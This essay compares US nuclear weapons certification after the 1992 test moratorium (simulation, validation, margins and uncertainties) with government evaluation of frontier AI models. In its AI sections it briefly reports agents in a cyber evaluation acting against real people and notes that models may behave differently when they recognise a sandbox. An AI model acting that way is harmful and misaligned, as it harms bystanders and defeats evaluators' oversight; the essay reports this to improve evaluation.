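# What government evaluators of AI models can learn from nuclear weapons certification at the US national laboratories

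## Certifying weapons without full tests, and evaluating AI models

The United States keeps a stockpile of nuclear weapons whose designs date from the Cold War, and it has not exploded one since September 1992. Every year the directors of three national laboratories must still tell the President whether those weapons are safe and would work. They draw on old test data, laboratory experiments, computer simulation, inspections of the weapons and criticism from independent teams.

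Government evaluators of artificial intelligence have a similar task. They try to judge in advance how much harm a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could do or help someone do. The weapons laboratories have spent more than thirty years certifying weapons they are not allowed to test fully. Few writers have compared the two fields, so any case for borrowing methods rests mostly on inference from what people in each field have published about their own work.

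### The three laboratories and the 1992 moratorium

Los Alamos National Laboratory, in New Mexico, was founded in 1943. Sandia began as its Z-Division and became a separate laboratory in 1949. Lawrence Livermore, in California, was founded in 1952. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a study that Congress ordered, describes how the three laboratories divide the work. Los Alamos and Livermore, the two design laboratories, design the nuclear explosive package, the part that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers the rest of the weapon, including the radars. All three work for the National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency responsible for the stockpile.

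Because of this division, the laboratories differ in how much they can test. Sandia can test most of what it makes. According to the National Academies, its engineers still fly warheads on their delivery systems with a mock nuclear package inside, and they put full systems through environmental tests on the ground. Los Alamos and Livermore have no equivalent test for the nuclear package itself. The lack of a full test therefore leaves a gap in the evidence about one part of the weapon, though all the other parts exist to serve it.

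For 47 years the design laboratories did have such a test. In *Developing the Annual Assessment*, Wallace (2018), then director of Los Alamos, counts 1,030 American tests, from Trinity in 1945 to an underground shot called Divider on 23 September 1992. At the height of the Cold War there was about one a week, according to Reis (2016), who later ran the Energy Department's defence programmes. Congress then added a nine-month moratorium to an energy spending bill through the Hatfield-Exon-Mitchell amendment. President George H. W. Bush signed the bill "very reluctantly", in the words of von Hippel (2019), in *Decision to End US Nuclear Testing*. President Clinton extended the moratorium and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty. The Senate has never ratified the treaty, but the United States has observed its terms.

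In 1995 Clinton announced that testing would be replaced by stockpile stewardship, the programme that maintains and assesses the weapons without explosive tests. A small group from the three laboratories and the Energy Department, chaired by Reis and including George Miller of Livermore, had devised it. They had to find another source of confidence in the weapons and another way to maintain the skills that testing had kept up. Reis recalls in *The big science of stockpile stewardship* that the group assumed the stockpile would shrink to between 1,500 and 5,000 weapons over twenty years and that the types would stay much the same. A National Academies report on the technical issues of a test ban put the active stockpile at eight nuclear designs. Stewardship therefore started with a small number of designs, all from the testing era, and was not expected to certify a new kind of weapon.

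The money went into experimental facilities and computing. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a very large laser. Los Alamos got a machine that takes X-ray pictures of imploding mock-ups, and a simulation programme supplied all three laboratories with supercomputers. The laboratories also developed a much more formal system for reviewing one another's work, because designers could no longer use a nuclear test to find out whether a colleague's doubts were right.

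### Certification and annual assessment

The laboratories make two kinds of judgement about a weapon, which outsiders easily confuse. One is certification, a laboratory's formal statement that a weapon type meets its requirements. A laboratory certifies a weapon type when it is new and must certify it again when the design changes. Nearly all the recent cases come from life-extension programmes, in which the laboratories and factories refurbish every weapon of a type or replace its ageing parts. For example, if a plant can no longer make a material and substitutes another, the laboratory has to certify that the altered weapon still meets its requirements.

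Certification is a claim about a weapon's design, and the annual assessment checks whether that claim still holds for weapons in service as they age. The National Academies define assessment as analysing all the relevant data about a weapon type, from inspections, experiments and past nuclear tests, to gauge whether its safety, security or reliability is in doubt. The work includes simulations consistent with those data. Each laboratory director then writes a letter, which goes to the President through the Secretaries of Energy and Defense. According to Wallace, the letter includes a statement on whether the laboratory can maintain the certification of its weapons without nuclear testing.

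A designer certifying a truly new weapon has to predict how it will behave, while an assessor mostly has to decide whether a small, known change matters. Since 1992, American practice has stayed close to assessment. Miller (2025), in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing*, compares the refurbished weapons to a restored Chevrolet from the 1980s, which is not really new. He adds that the programme is only now starting on designs that differ in some details from anything the country has exploded. In his view, these designs remain within the range that past tests covered well, and the questions they raise fall between certifying a new weapon and assessing a small change.

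### What explosive tests proved

People usually say that nuclear tests settled whether a weapon worked, and that after testing ended in 1992 the laboratories had to rely on second-best evidence. People inside the system have talked this way too. The National Academies call a nuclear test "in some sense the ultimate 'peer review'" of a design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile* describes testing as the essential experiment that gave scientists confidence in their calculations, and quotes Miller: "Careers were made and broken at the [Nevada] Test Site."

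Miller argues in a November 2025 paper that the story is wrong about what the tests proved. His central claim is that "nuclear weapons were never certified by nuclear tests." Miller was responsible for more than a dozen nuclear tests, later ran Livermore's weapons programme and then directed the laboratory.

He gives several reasons. The United States never tested any weapon in statistically meaningful numbers, either in one configuration or across the range of conditions it might meet in use. With very few exceptions, it also never exploded a stockpiled weapon in the way the military meant to use it. The test teams made compromises, some of them extensive, and then relied on calculation and technical judgement to connect the device they tested underground with the weapon in the arsenal. Instruments could also record little information from inside an exploding weapon, so the teams could infer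 the total energy released and some other gross features but seldom learned why the device had behaved as it did.

Miller does not give the arithmetic behind "statistically meaningful". If a weapon works with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all succeed is *p* to the power *n*. If that chance is below 5 per cent, a statistician would reject that value of *p* at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Three successes out of three therefore rule out only reliabilities below about 37 per cent. To claim 95 per cent reliability from tests alone, a laboratory would need 59 successes in a row, all on the same design and under realistic conditions. The total of 1,030 tests was spread over five decades of changing designs, so only a fraction of them apply to any one design.

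Miller therefore concludes that certification was always a judgement by experts who weighed every kind of evidence they had: tests, simulations, non-nuclear experiments, the size of the safety margins and the objections of other experts. He states explicitly that such a judgement is not a proof. In his account, the end of testing changed the questions and the tools but not the basis of the judgement.

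Miller has a stake in arguing that tests never proved very much. He helped to design stewardship, which does without them, and he wrote the paper to rebut the analyst Mark Schneider's call for renewed testing. Still, the sampling point holds whoever makes it, and Miller had earlier opposed further limits on testing, telling a House panel in March 1992 that they would be imprudent.

The weaker part is the suggestion that little changed. The National Academies report that test results were "sometimes strikingly different from the best predictions then available", and Miller gives an example from his own work. In 1974 he joined a team whose design for part of the B77 bomb did not perform as expected. It relied on concepts that the available design tools could not yet handle. About four months later, the team had successfully tested a new design. A single explosion cannot show that thousands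 of weapons will work, but it can prove designers wrong, however senior they are. The main thing the laboratories gave up in 1992 was this chance to have their predictions clearly contradicted. Much of what they have built since makes more sense as an attempt to find their errors by other means.

### What a frontier model evaluation is

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do, especially something dangerous. The cheapest sort is an automated benchmark: a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a program to run them and score the answers. One recent example is DualChem, a benchmark for chemistry risks that the company Scale AI made in partnership with the US government's evaluator, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a high score on chemistry questions does not show that a person with bad intentions would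 get any further with the model than without it. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, concedes that benchmarks cannot meet every objective of an evaluation, and describes consistent practice in the field as only beginning to emerge. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the US Commerce Department.)

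An uplift study goes at the question more directly, by measuring how much better people do at a task when they have the model. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model would help novices with a difficult and dangerous laboratory procedure. The evaluator picks a harmless procedure that needs the same skills, recruits 200 volunteers, and by lot gives half of them the model and the other half an ordinary internet search. If 40 of the first hundred succeed and 25 of the second, the uplift is 15 percentage points. With groups of that size the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 28 points, so the evaluator could say with some confidence that the model helps, and could not say by how much. Government guidance on such studies is very new: NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened a first draft for comment on 24 November. ("SI" is for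 "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.)

Two government bodies do most of the AI evaluation discussed here: the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). UK AISI, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, has tested frontier models for three years. It says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to impose requirements on developers. CAISI is housed at NIST and by October 2026 had taken the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

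Both the volunteers' procedure and the model itself may be stand-ins. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, reports that the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. That is sensible, because safeguards can hide an ability that a determined user might later get at, but the tested model then differs from the one the public will use. Someone has to reason from the tested model to the released one, from the harmless procedure to the harmful one, and from volunteers with a few days to a group with a year. Miller describes the test teams in Nevada reasoning in the same way, from the device they exploded to the weapon in the arsenal.

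### What "cannot be tested directly" means for each

ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, draws a useful contrast with cars. The US road safety agency crashes cars with dummies inside into walls and publishes the results. The test closely resembles the crashes people fear, and the wrecked car matches the ones on sale.

The laboratories know how to test a nuclear weapon by exploding it, but they are prohibited from doing so, so they test everything short of a nuclear explosion. The directors' yearly letters also cover the country's readiness to resume explosive tests. A test explosion destroys the weapon being tested, so even when these tests were allowed, the results always applied to other weapons of the same design.

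AI models present nearly the reverse case. An evaluator who has access to a model can run it thousands of times without damaging it. (Developers grant access voluntarily, and *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that UK AISI might not get it for the two companies' newest systems.) The 59 trials that no weapons laboratory could run would take an afternoon. But nobody may stage the events that evaluators worry about, such as a crippling cyberattack or a deliberate epidemic, and even partly realistic tests carry risks. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to match the tools of a real attacker, and that in a few runs the agents took action against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests while it tightened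 controls.

An evaluator also cannot try every future use. A warhead has one function and a written list of conditions in which it must perform. A general-purpose model has no such list, because people will connect it to software that does not exist yet and ask it for things that no tester thought of. A million trials would show precisely how the model behaves in the situations tested, but not how far those results apply to other situations.

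Because the two obstacles differ, a method that gets around one may not help with the other. By Miller's own account, stewardship is valid only while changed weapons stay close to designs that the United States once exploded and keep sufficient margins against failure. Otherwise, the same simulations and reviewers would deserve much less trust. Each of the laboratories' practices depends on some condition like this. Before copying a practice, an AI evaluator should ask what condition it depends on and whether AI evaluation meets that condition.

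## Past tests, laboratory experiments and simulation

While the United States was still testing, weapon designers could use computer codes that were partly wrong. Martz (2014), a plutonium specialist at Los Alamos, calls nuclear testing "the world's biggest shortcut" in his lecture *Without Testing*. A team needed to know just enough to build a device and make a good guess at how it would perform. It then exploded the device in Nevada, and if the device worked, the laboratory froze the design and copied it as exactly as it could. When a code's prediction didn't match the test result, the designers tuned the code. According to a briefing by Los Alamos National Laboratory (2012), the tuned codes could predict how similar weapons would perform, but a different type of weapon needed new tests.

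Stewardship had to start with individual materials and processes. As Martz explains, the laboratories set out to measure how each one behaves, turn those findings into mathematical models, and combine the models into one calculation of a whole weapon. They can't compare that calculation with a new explosion, so they build trust in it in stages.

### From a working code to a trusted prediction

The work starts with verification, which means checking that a code solves its equations correctly. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (Jakeman, Barba and colleagues, 2025), whose lead author works at Sandia, describes a standard technique. The analyst invents a solution, works backwards to the problem it would solve, and gives the code that problem. The code divides space into small cells, and its error should shrink at a rate known from theory as the cells get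 smaller. If the error is proportional to the square of the cell width, halving the width should cut the error to a quarter. If the error only halves, the code has a bug or the cells are still too coarse.

Nobody knows the exact solution to a realistic problem, so the analyst compares results from successively finer grids. Suppose the same method gives 10.40 on a coarse grid and 10.10 on a grid twice as fine. If halving the grid spacing divides the error by four, the finer result's error is a third of the difference between the two results, or 0.10, and the exact solution to the equations is close to 10.00. This estimate requires no experiment, but the equations themselves may still be wrong.

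The weapons codes are also hard to verify because they are long and poorly documented. A National Academies review of the laboratories' science found that a typical Livermore code had between 750,000 and a million lines, plus shared libraries of about three million. Livermore and Los Alamos had no systematic documentation of the physics and algorithms in their codes and relied on the developers to remember them.

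The next step is validation, which means checking that a model's results match the real thing it represents. The laboratories do this piece by piece. At Los Alamos, a gas gun in a sealed box fires projectiles into plutonium samples at up to about 4,000 miles an hour, and researchers measure how much the metal compresses. The laboratory's X-ray machine photographs imploding mock-ups that contain a harmless substitute for the fissile plutonium. In Nevada, teams implode real plutonium in amounts too small to sustain a chain reaction. Reis reports that instruments now record these implosions far more precisely than they could in the testing era, which makes the implosions a severe test of both the codes and the designers who predict the results.

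Whether a model passes a test can depend on which quantity is measured. The National Academies' *Charting a Path in a Shifting Technical and Geopolitical Landscape* (2023) gives an example from the chemistry of explosives. A simple classical theory of detonation in gases is often right to within 1 or 2 per cent for some quantities, but later experiments showed that its figures for others, such as pressure, were off by 10 to 15 per cent. An experimenter who measured only the first kind of quantity would have judged the theory sound. The choice of data matters too. Calibration adjusts a model's inputs until its output fits observations, so the model will naturally look good on the data used to calibrate it. Jakeman and colleagues say that validation data must be independent of calibration data.

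The laboratories then use the old nuclear tests to baseline a weapon, which means building a simulation that reproduces, to the accuracy needed, the weapon's whole history of nuclear and non-nuclear tests. According to the National Academies, Livermore had to create a new baseline for a cruise missile warhead designed by Los Alamos when it took over the warhead in 2001.

Baselining depends on good records. Los Alamos National Laboratory keeps tens of millions of them in a classified library. Each nuclear test has a folder with drawings of the parts, the layout of the instruments and documentation of all the data acquired. Before the pandemic, more than 100 weapons scientists and engineers commonly used the collection each day, and the coordinator of the annual assessment calls it the starting point of every year's work. Sandia has done something similar on a smaller scale. In 2006 it lost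 the reactor in which it exposed electronics to radiation. Its staff then stored the old measurements and used them to validate the models that replaced the reactor.

The laboratories complete all these steps before they predict anything untested, and they try to keep those predictions close to past tests. A nuclear weapon multiplies energy so steeply that a small disturbance early in the process can greatly change the final yield. The National Academies warn that methods calibrated on old tests do not predict outside the range of those tests, and that laboratory staff regard them as possibly invalid after a change in a weapon's design, manufacture or even age. Since every weapon ages, the stockpile is slowly moving away from the tested designs even if nobody modifies it. Miller answers that the laboratories can measure many effects of ageing directly or in scaled-down experiments, then compare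 the remaining uncertainty with the weapon's margin against failure.

### One set of physics for a whole family of tests

A simulation code can reproduce every test in the archive and still deserve little trust. Suppose a code has one adjustable number that raises or lowers the calculated yield, and designers compare its results with twelve old tests of related designs. If they choose a new value for each test, the code will match all twelve yields whatever physics it contains, so the matches are not evidence that the physics is right. If they set the number using one test and keep it fixed, each of the other eleven tests could show that the code is wrong.

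Adjusting a number in a code to match each test also hides errors that cancel out. The code might overstate how much energy reaches a component and overstate the losses there by the same amount. The total would then be right for that design but wrong for the next one, where the proportions differ. The designers would adjust the number again without finding either error.

Miller says this was roughly the situation in the testing era, when designers often needed different calibrations for different tests within one design family. He reports that today's codes match all the tests of broad categories of warhead at once, often without significant changes to the calibration. He acknowledges that no single approach can yet describe the entire archive.

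The laboratories have caught at least one apparent success of the older kind. Staff told the earlier National Academies committee that they had replaced an old equation of state (the relation between a material's pressure, density and temperature) with a more modern one, and the results got worse. The old equation may have been cancelling an error elsewhere. After getting new data, staff went back to the new equation and expected to improve the code. The committee also heard how much one code's simulation of an implosion changed with the parameter values, the physical model and the numerical method. All three mattered, but the parameter values mattered least, even though early work on uncertainty had concentrated on varying them.

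Sources disagree about how much of the old tuning survives. Miller wrote in 2025 that significant adjustments are gone, but in 2023 the National Academies wrote that the tools used to design the current stockpile "continue to rely heavily on calibration with underground test data". They may both be right, since a code can match many old tests and still be unreliable for a design unlike any of them. The Academies' view is safer for an outsider to adopt, because the evidence for Miller's is mostly classified. Neither account dwells on the fact that the designers already know how all the old tests came out. Each time they revise a code because it missed a test result, that test stops being an independent check. Only a new experiment, with the prediction written down beforehand, can test the code against a result they don't already know.

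### The missing energy

In the 1960s Livermore developed its first codes that modeled radiation and moving matter in two dimensions. When designers applied them to past tests, some of the energy seemed to be missing, so the tests appeared to violate the conservation of energy. The laboratories called this the energy balance problem. They continued to design weapons and explode them successfully for decades without solving it, but it became pressing when testing stopped.

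Omar Hurricane, a Livermore physicist, led a team that spent about ten years on a problem of this kind. Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009) does not name the anomaly, which is classified, but Miller, who nominated Hurricane, said he had worked on it himself nearly thirty years earlier. The team identified the physical processes responsible, built computational tools to make predictions about them, and ran experiments to validate the theory. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon among its achievements.

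For about thirty years, skilled designers built working weapons with codes they knew were wrong about something basic. The weapons' success was evidence for the designs and the tuning, but hardly any evidence for the physics in the codes. The designers knew about the problem only because their calculations violated conservation of energy, which holds in every test, whatever the design.

The public record is much clearer that Hurricane's team explained the anomaly than that the codes can predict without tuning. The earlier National Academies review, published after Hurricane's award, reported that code developers still lacked a robust ability to predict "energy flows", among other things, without calibrating to experiments case by case, though that phrase may cover more than this anomaly.

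### The ignition forecast that failed, and the one that succeeded

The National Ignition Facility offered a rare public view of predictions made with the same kind of code. Its 192 laser beams heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of fusion fuel. The aim was ignition, when the fusion reaction releases more energy than it took to start it. Science News' *Ignition Failed* describes simulations with more than a million lines of code each, built on measurements including those from hundreds of thermonuclear explosions. Many predicted the laser would ignite the fuel comfortably.

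*External Review of the National Ignition Campaign* (Crandall, 2012) summarised the views of outside experts a few months before the first campaign ended. The team had reached 0.1 on a scale where 1.0 stood for a capsule that released a megajoule of fusion energy. The reviewers praised the laser and the instruments, leaving the models as the source of the problem. To make the simulations match the observed implosions, the team had to apply an ad hoc, time-varying correction of up to 60 per cent to the radiation driving the capsule. A better equation of state for the capsule's outer layer later cut the correction to about 20 per cent. Layers of material also mixed together under gentler conditions than the codes had allowed for. The reviewers worried most that, with such large gaps between simulation and experiment, the codes were of little use for choosing the next experiment.

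Later three-dimensional simulations helped explain the shortfall. Reis reports that small flaws and asymmetries distorted the implosions far more than anyone had realised. Even the plastic membrane that held the capsule in place, 110 billionths of a metre thick, made a substantial difference. Physics Today's *NIF may never ignite, DOE admits* (2016) quotes an official review from that year, which concluded that the codes were "not capturing the necessary physics" to predict ignition with confidence, and that not appreciating this had contributed to the failure. One critic, Stephen Bodner, had published a warning about instabilities in 1995, before the laser was built.

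Success took another ten years. On 5 December 2022 a capsule released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, and Lawrence Livermore had repeated the result four times by 2025 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2025). *Collaboration achieves fusion ignition* (Gibson, 2025) reports that a team led by Los Alamos has since reached ignition with the same laser.

This time the forecast was better and more modest. According to Imperial College London, a prediction made a week before the shot, based on past shots, large numbers of simulations and statistical learning, put the chance of ignition at around 50 per cent. That was much higher than for any earlier design, though accounts differ on the exact figure. *Predicting fusion ignition at the National Ignition Facility with physics-informed deep learning* (Spears, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) later described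 the method. A single success cannot show that 50 per cent was the right number, since it fits a forecast of 80 per cent even better. But the forecasters had stated their doubt as a number and had used a decade of failed shots to arrive at it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) now plans to raise the laser's energy from 2.2 to 2.6 megajoules and expects this to make yields above 30 megajoules possible, another forecast that can be publicly tested.

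Experts disagree about what the episode implies for the weapons codes. Bodner told Physics Today that conditions in the laser differ fundamentally from those in a weapon, and that applying its results to weapons would be irresponsible. Crandall, who had helped to oversee the facility, disagreed, and thought the failure itself had been valuable because it made weapons scientists warier of extrapolating from old nuclear tests. Miller, who once ran the programme that built the laser, sees the eventual success as support for stewardship's whole approach. The decade of corrections weakens his argument, because the ignition team could fire again after every failed attempt, which a team certifying a warhead cannot do.

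The failure fits the rule about staying close to tested designs. An ignition capsule was very different from anything in the archive, and data from hundreds of bombs did not make the prediction accurate. The failure also shows how experts' predictions can become more confident by the time they reach the public. Miller repeats a colleague's recollection that a National Academy of Sciences panel, whose 1997 report called ignition likely, privately gave it even odds. He considers overconfidence the major risk for the laboratories today, and doubts that a few demonstration tests would cure it, because they would probably go as planned and make people more confident.

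### Simulating the surroundings of an AI model

An AI evaluator can run the model itself instead of a code that imitates it, but has to simulate everything around the model, using sandboxes, mock users and proxy tasks. A sandbox is an isolated computer system set up to resemble a real one, such as a company's network. Mock users are hired people or other AI models that play a customer or a criminal. Proxy tasks are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, like the volunteers' procedure in an uplift study.

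Verification carries over almost unchanged to simulated tests of AI models. Before testing a model on a simulated break-in, an evaluator can run a script known to complete it and confirm that the scoring program awards full marks, then run a script that does nothing and confirm that it scores zero. If the first script fails, the task is broken, and a model's failure on it would not be evidence that the model lacks the ability. Developers can check a weapons code in the same way by choosing a solution, working out the problem it solves, and confirming that the code recovers the solution.

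Validation is harder, because it needs results from outside the simulation. The clearest published comparisons are between a model's own test scores and the results of trials with people. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the public ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants, randomly chosen, consulted one of three AI models, while the others used any source they liked. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the group without them. The researchers also tried simulated users in place of people, but the simulations did not predict these failures.

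A second trial is closer to what government evaluators worry about. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 novices for laboratory tasks that together represented a difficult procedure in virology. AI models were already scoring well on biology benchmarks, yet only 5.2 per cent of the novices with access to models completed the core sequence, against 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet. Those with models did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Because so few people finished, the estimate is imprecise, and a rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with the models to 6 points better. The trial makes a very large effect unlikely for those models and novices, but the models could still have nearly doubled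 a small success rate.

All the models in these trials are now well behind the frontier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. The finding that a model's score differs from the results people get using it is more durable, but evaluators would have to measure the gap again for each generation. They also can't simply mark benchmark scores down by a fixed amount. In both trials, testing the models without people made them look more useful than they were. The UK AISI cyber tests described earlier suggest the opposite error, because a sealed sandbox would have missed the agents' actions against real people. A model may also recognise a sandbox and behave differently inside it. The correction therefore changes in size and direction from case to case, much like the one the ignition team had to apply to its X-rays, which is a sign that nobody yet understands the cause.

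### Doing without equations and an archive

Physicists write a weapons code from laws they have tested independently of any weapon. Jakeman and colleagues contrast this with machine learning, which extracts possibly non-causal relationships from data. Their subject is machine-learning models of physical systems such as glaciers, and they set aside the social questions raised by AI in general use. Applying their advice to frontier models is therefore an inference, but the difficulty they describe is at least as bad there. For most neural networks no theory gives the rate at which error should fall, so the test with shrinking cells is unavailable. Evaluators also have no equivalent of energy conservation to check a result against. If a model scores 40 per cent on a cyber test when a determined attacker would get 70 per cent from it, nothing in the result will look odd.

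As a partial substitute, they recommend repetition under varied conditions. A developer of such a model should retrain it with different data samples and random starting points, report how much the error changes, and check the result on data not used in training. A government evaluator usually cannot retrain a frontier model, but can vary the wording, the tools, the time allowed and the choice of tasks. The laboratories' experience suggests starting with the choice of tasks. The choice of physical model mattered more there than the parameter settings, and in an AI evaluation the choice of proxy task may well matter more than the random variation between runs, which is what error bars usually cover.

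Jakeman and colleagues also ask modellers to state in advance the conditions under which they verify, calibrate, validate and finally use a model. In their glacier example, modellers verify the model on simplified ice sheets with known solutions, calibrate it to the glacier's present surface speed, validate it against the last decade's retreat, and then use it to project ice loss by 2100. Fewer data are available for the later, more important stages. An AI evaluator could lay out the same sequence, with verification on tasks with planted answers, calibration in pilot runs to adjust the tools, validation in a trial with novices, and application to a hostile group with a year to work. Writing this down would make the jump from the trial to the hostile group hard to overlook.

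Nobody has a good way to quantify that jump. *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025), by Wu, Moloko and colleagues, one of whom works for the US nuclear regulator, lists five sources of error in learned models: noisy data, gaps in the data, extrapolation, an unsuitable model and the randomness of training. Analysts can usually measure only their combined effect, whereas the error sources in a physics code are easier to separate. Some statistical models at least give larger uncertainty estimates as they move away from their data. But when Wu and colleagues compared several methods of estimating the uncertainty of neural networks, the methods gave different answers. The problem is worse for a benchmark score, because its error bar covers only the tasks in the benchmark.

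The test archive may be the easier of the two gaps to fill. Evaluators have no set of a thousand full-scale events and would not want one, but a retired AI model, unlike an exploded bomb, can be run again. If developers kept old models available and shared records of how people had used them, an evaluator could apply a new test to five or six past models and check whether the results match what happened after each release. As in baselining, the evaluator should use the same settings for every model. If the scoring has to be readjusted for each one, the test has been fitted to past results, as the old weapons codes were.

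Even then, the evaluator would be predicting the next model from earlier ones, and the laboratories' last rule is hard to apply to such predictions. A weapon designer can say how close a refurbished warhead is to a tested one, because the differences are a changed material or a slightly altered part. AI researchers have no agreed measure of how similar two models are. A new model from the same developer, built by much the same methods, may have an ability that none of its predecessors showed.

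## Measuring margin against uncertainty

When a simulation predicts that a warhead part will deliver more than it has to, an assessor still needs to know how much more, and how wrong the prediction could be. Since about 2001 the laboratories have compared those two quantities with a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). It builds on the old engineering practice of designing bridges for more load than expected, because traffic and steel both vary. Engineers use QMU to check whether such a margin is large enough, given how much they don't know.

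### Gates and cliffs

Suppose a battery must deliver 100 units of energy to start a machine. The best estimate is that it delivers 130, with an uncertainty, U, of 12. The margin, M, is the best estimate minus the threshold, so M = 130 − 100 = 30. The ratio M/U is 30/12, or 2.5, so the battery would fail to start the machine only if the estimate were too high by more than 2.5 times its uncertainty.

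A nuclear weapon has to meet many such requirements in sequence. The laboratories call them performance gates, each a range of acceptable values for some quantity at a critical moment. The National Academies' *Overview*, the first chapter of a 2009 evaluation of QMU, gives an unclassified example. A detonator needs 100 volts to fire, and tests show that this threshold varies by no more than 5 volts. The firing system supplies 150 volts, give or take 10. The margin is 50 volts. U has to cover the uncertainty in both the threshold and the supplied voltage, so it is 15 volts, and the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 3.3.

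The method is meant for systems with cliffs, where a small shortfall causes complete failure. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)* (Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues, 2005) uses a petrol engine as an example. A spark below a certain energy does not ignite the fuel. Above that threshold, the fuel burns and releases almost the same amount of heat however strong the spark was. Engineers usually estimate an error in the output by multiplying the error in an input by the slope of the curve connecting them: δR = (∂R/∂x)δx. Well above the threshold, the slope is close to zero, so the formula implies that a weaker spark would make almost no difference. At the threshold, the slope is so steep that the formula breaks down. The distance to the threshold is a better guide in both places.

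How large the ratio should be depends on what U means. If U is an absolute bound on the error, any ratio above 1 is enough. If U is the standard deviation of a bell curve, Eardley and colleagues calculate that a ratio of 3 gives better than 99.8 per cent assurance. (They write 2, because they subtract U from the margin before dividing.) But errors don't always follow a bell curve. At a ratio of 2.5, the battery has a 0.6 per cent chance of failing with a bell curve and a 12 per cent chance with a Lorentzian curve, which has much longer tails, if the Lorentzian's half-width is 12 units. The laboratories have too few data on the nuclear package to tell which curve applies, so nobody can safely convert its ratio into a probability.

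Analysts use rules of thumb to judge the ratio of margin to uncertainty. *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin 2013), a guide for newcomers to the method at Livermore, treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and one below 2 as lower confidence. Below 2, it recommends a more detailed analysis, because a revised estimate could push the ratio under 1. Analysts also calculate the ratio for the worst conditions in which the weapon must work, which the guide calls "old and cold". A battery with a high ratio on a workbench might have a low one after twenty years in a cold bunker.

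### Variation and ignorance

The battery's 12 units of uncertainty could come from differences between batteries, or from doubt about how the chemistry behaves, even if all the batteries are alike. The National Academies' *Use of the QMU Methodology*, a later chapter of the same evaluation, uses two imaginary devices to show why the distinction matters. Because of loose manufacturing, only 90 per cent of copies of the first device work. Copies of the second are practically identical, but scientists are unsure of a material's properties. They are 90 per cent confident that every copy works, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that every copy fails. Using two copies of the first device raises the chance that at least one works to 99 per cent, while using two of the second leaves it at 90 per cent.

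Specialists call random variation aleatory uncertainty and lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. Spares and tighter manufacturing help with random variation, but reducing epistemic uncertainty requires new knowledge. One full test would settle the case of the identical devices, since all of them would behave like the one tested, but the laboratories gave up full tests in 1992. The National Academies recommend that the laboratories consider reporting a "probability of frequency", meaning how likely each possible success rate is to be the true one. For the device that varies at random, a success rate of 0.9 is almost certain. For the identical devices, there is a 90 per cent chance that the rate is 1 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.

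The distinction also affects how analysts should combine uncertainties. Adding them directly assumes the worst case, in which every error reduces the margin at once. If the errors are independent, some will usually offset others, so statisticians square the uncertainties, add the squares and take the square root. For the detonator, this root-sum-square method reduces the total uncertainty from 15 volts to 11.2 and raises the ratio of margin to uncertainty from 3.3 to 4.5, with no change to the hardware. Raboin uses the method for independent uncertainties. It is harder to justify when the uncertainties come from ignorance, because one mistaken assumption can affect several estimates. The National Academies add that when inputs are uncertain for lack of knowledge, an analyst can put bounds on the result but can't draw a probability curve for it.

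### From the 2003 paper to three reviews

The laboratories never had enough tests to measure the nuclear package's reliability. Raboin reports that they therefore assert a value of 1 for it when they calculate a weapon's overall reliability for the Defense Department. After testing ended, they also had trouble explaining what all their research was for. Eardley and colleagues recall that many outsiders saw it as "a giant sandbox". QMU was a response to both problems, and it was first used around 2000 to certify the refurbished W87 missile warhead.

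*National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (Goodwin and Juzaitis, 2006) sets out the method. Goodwin and Juzaitis drafted it in 2003, when they were associate directors at Livermore and Los Alamos. They divide the margin by the sum of the uncertainties and call the result a confidence ratio, which must exceed 1 for every critical item. To find those items, Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and placed gates at the critical points between them. Livermore gathered experts who worked down a tree of the weapon's functions and listed credible ways for each to fail. In one refurbishment, this watch list was compiled by a separate team from the one doing the work. Managers could then rank the items and spend money where the ratios were lowest.

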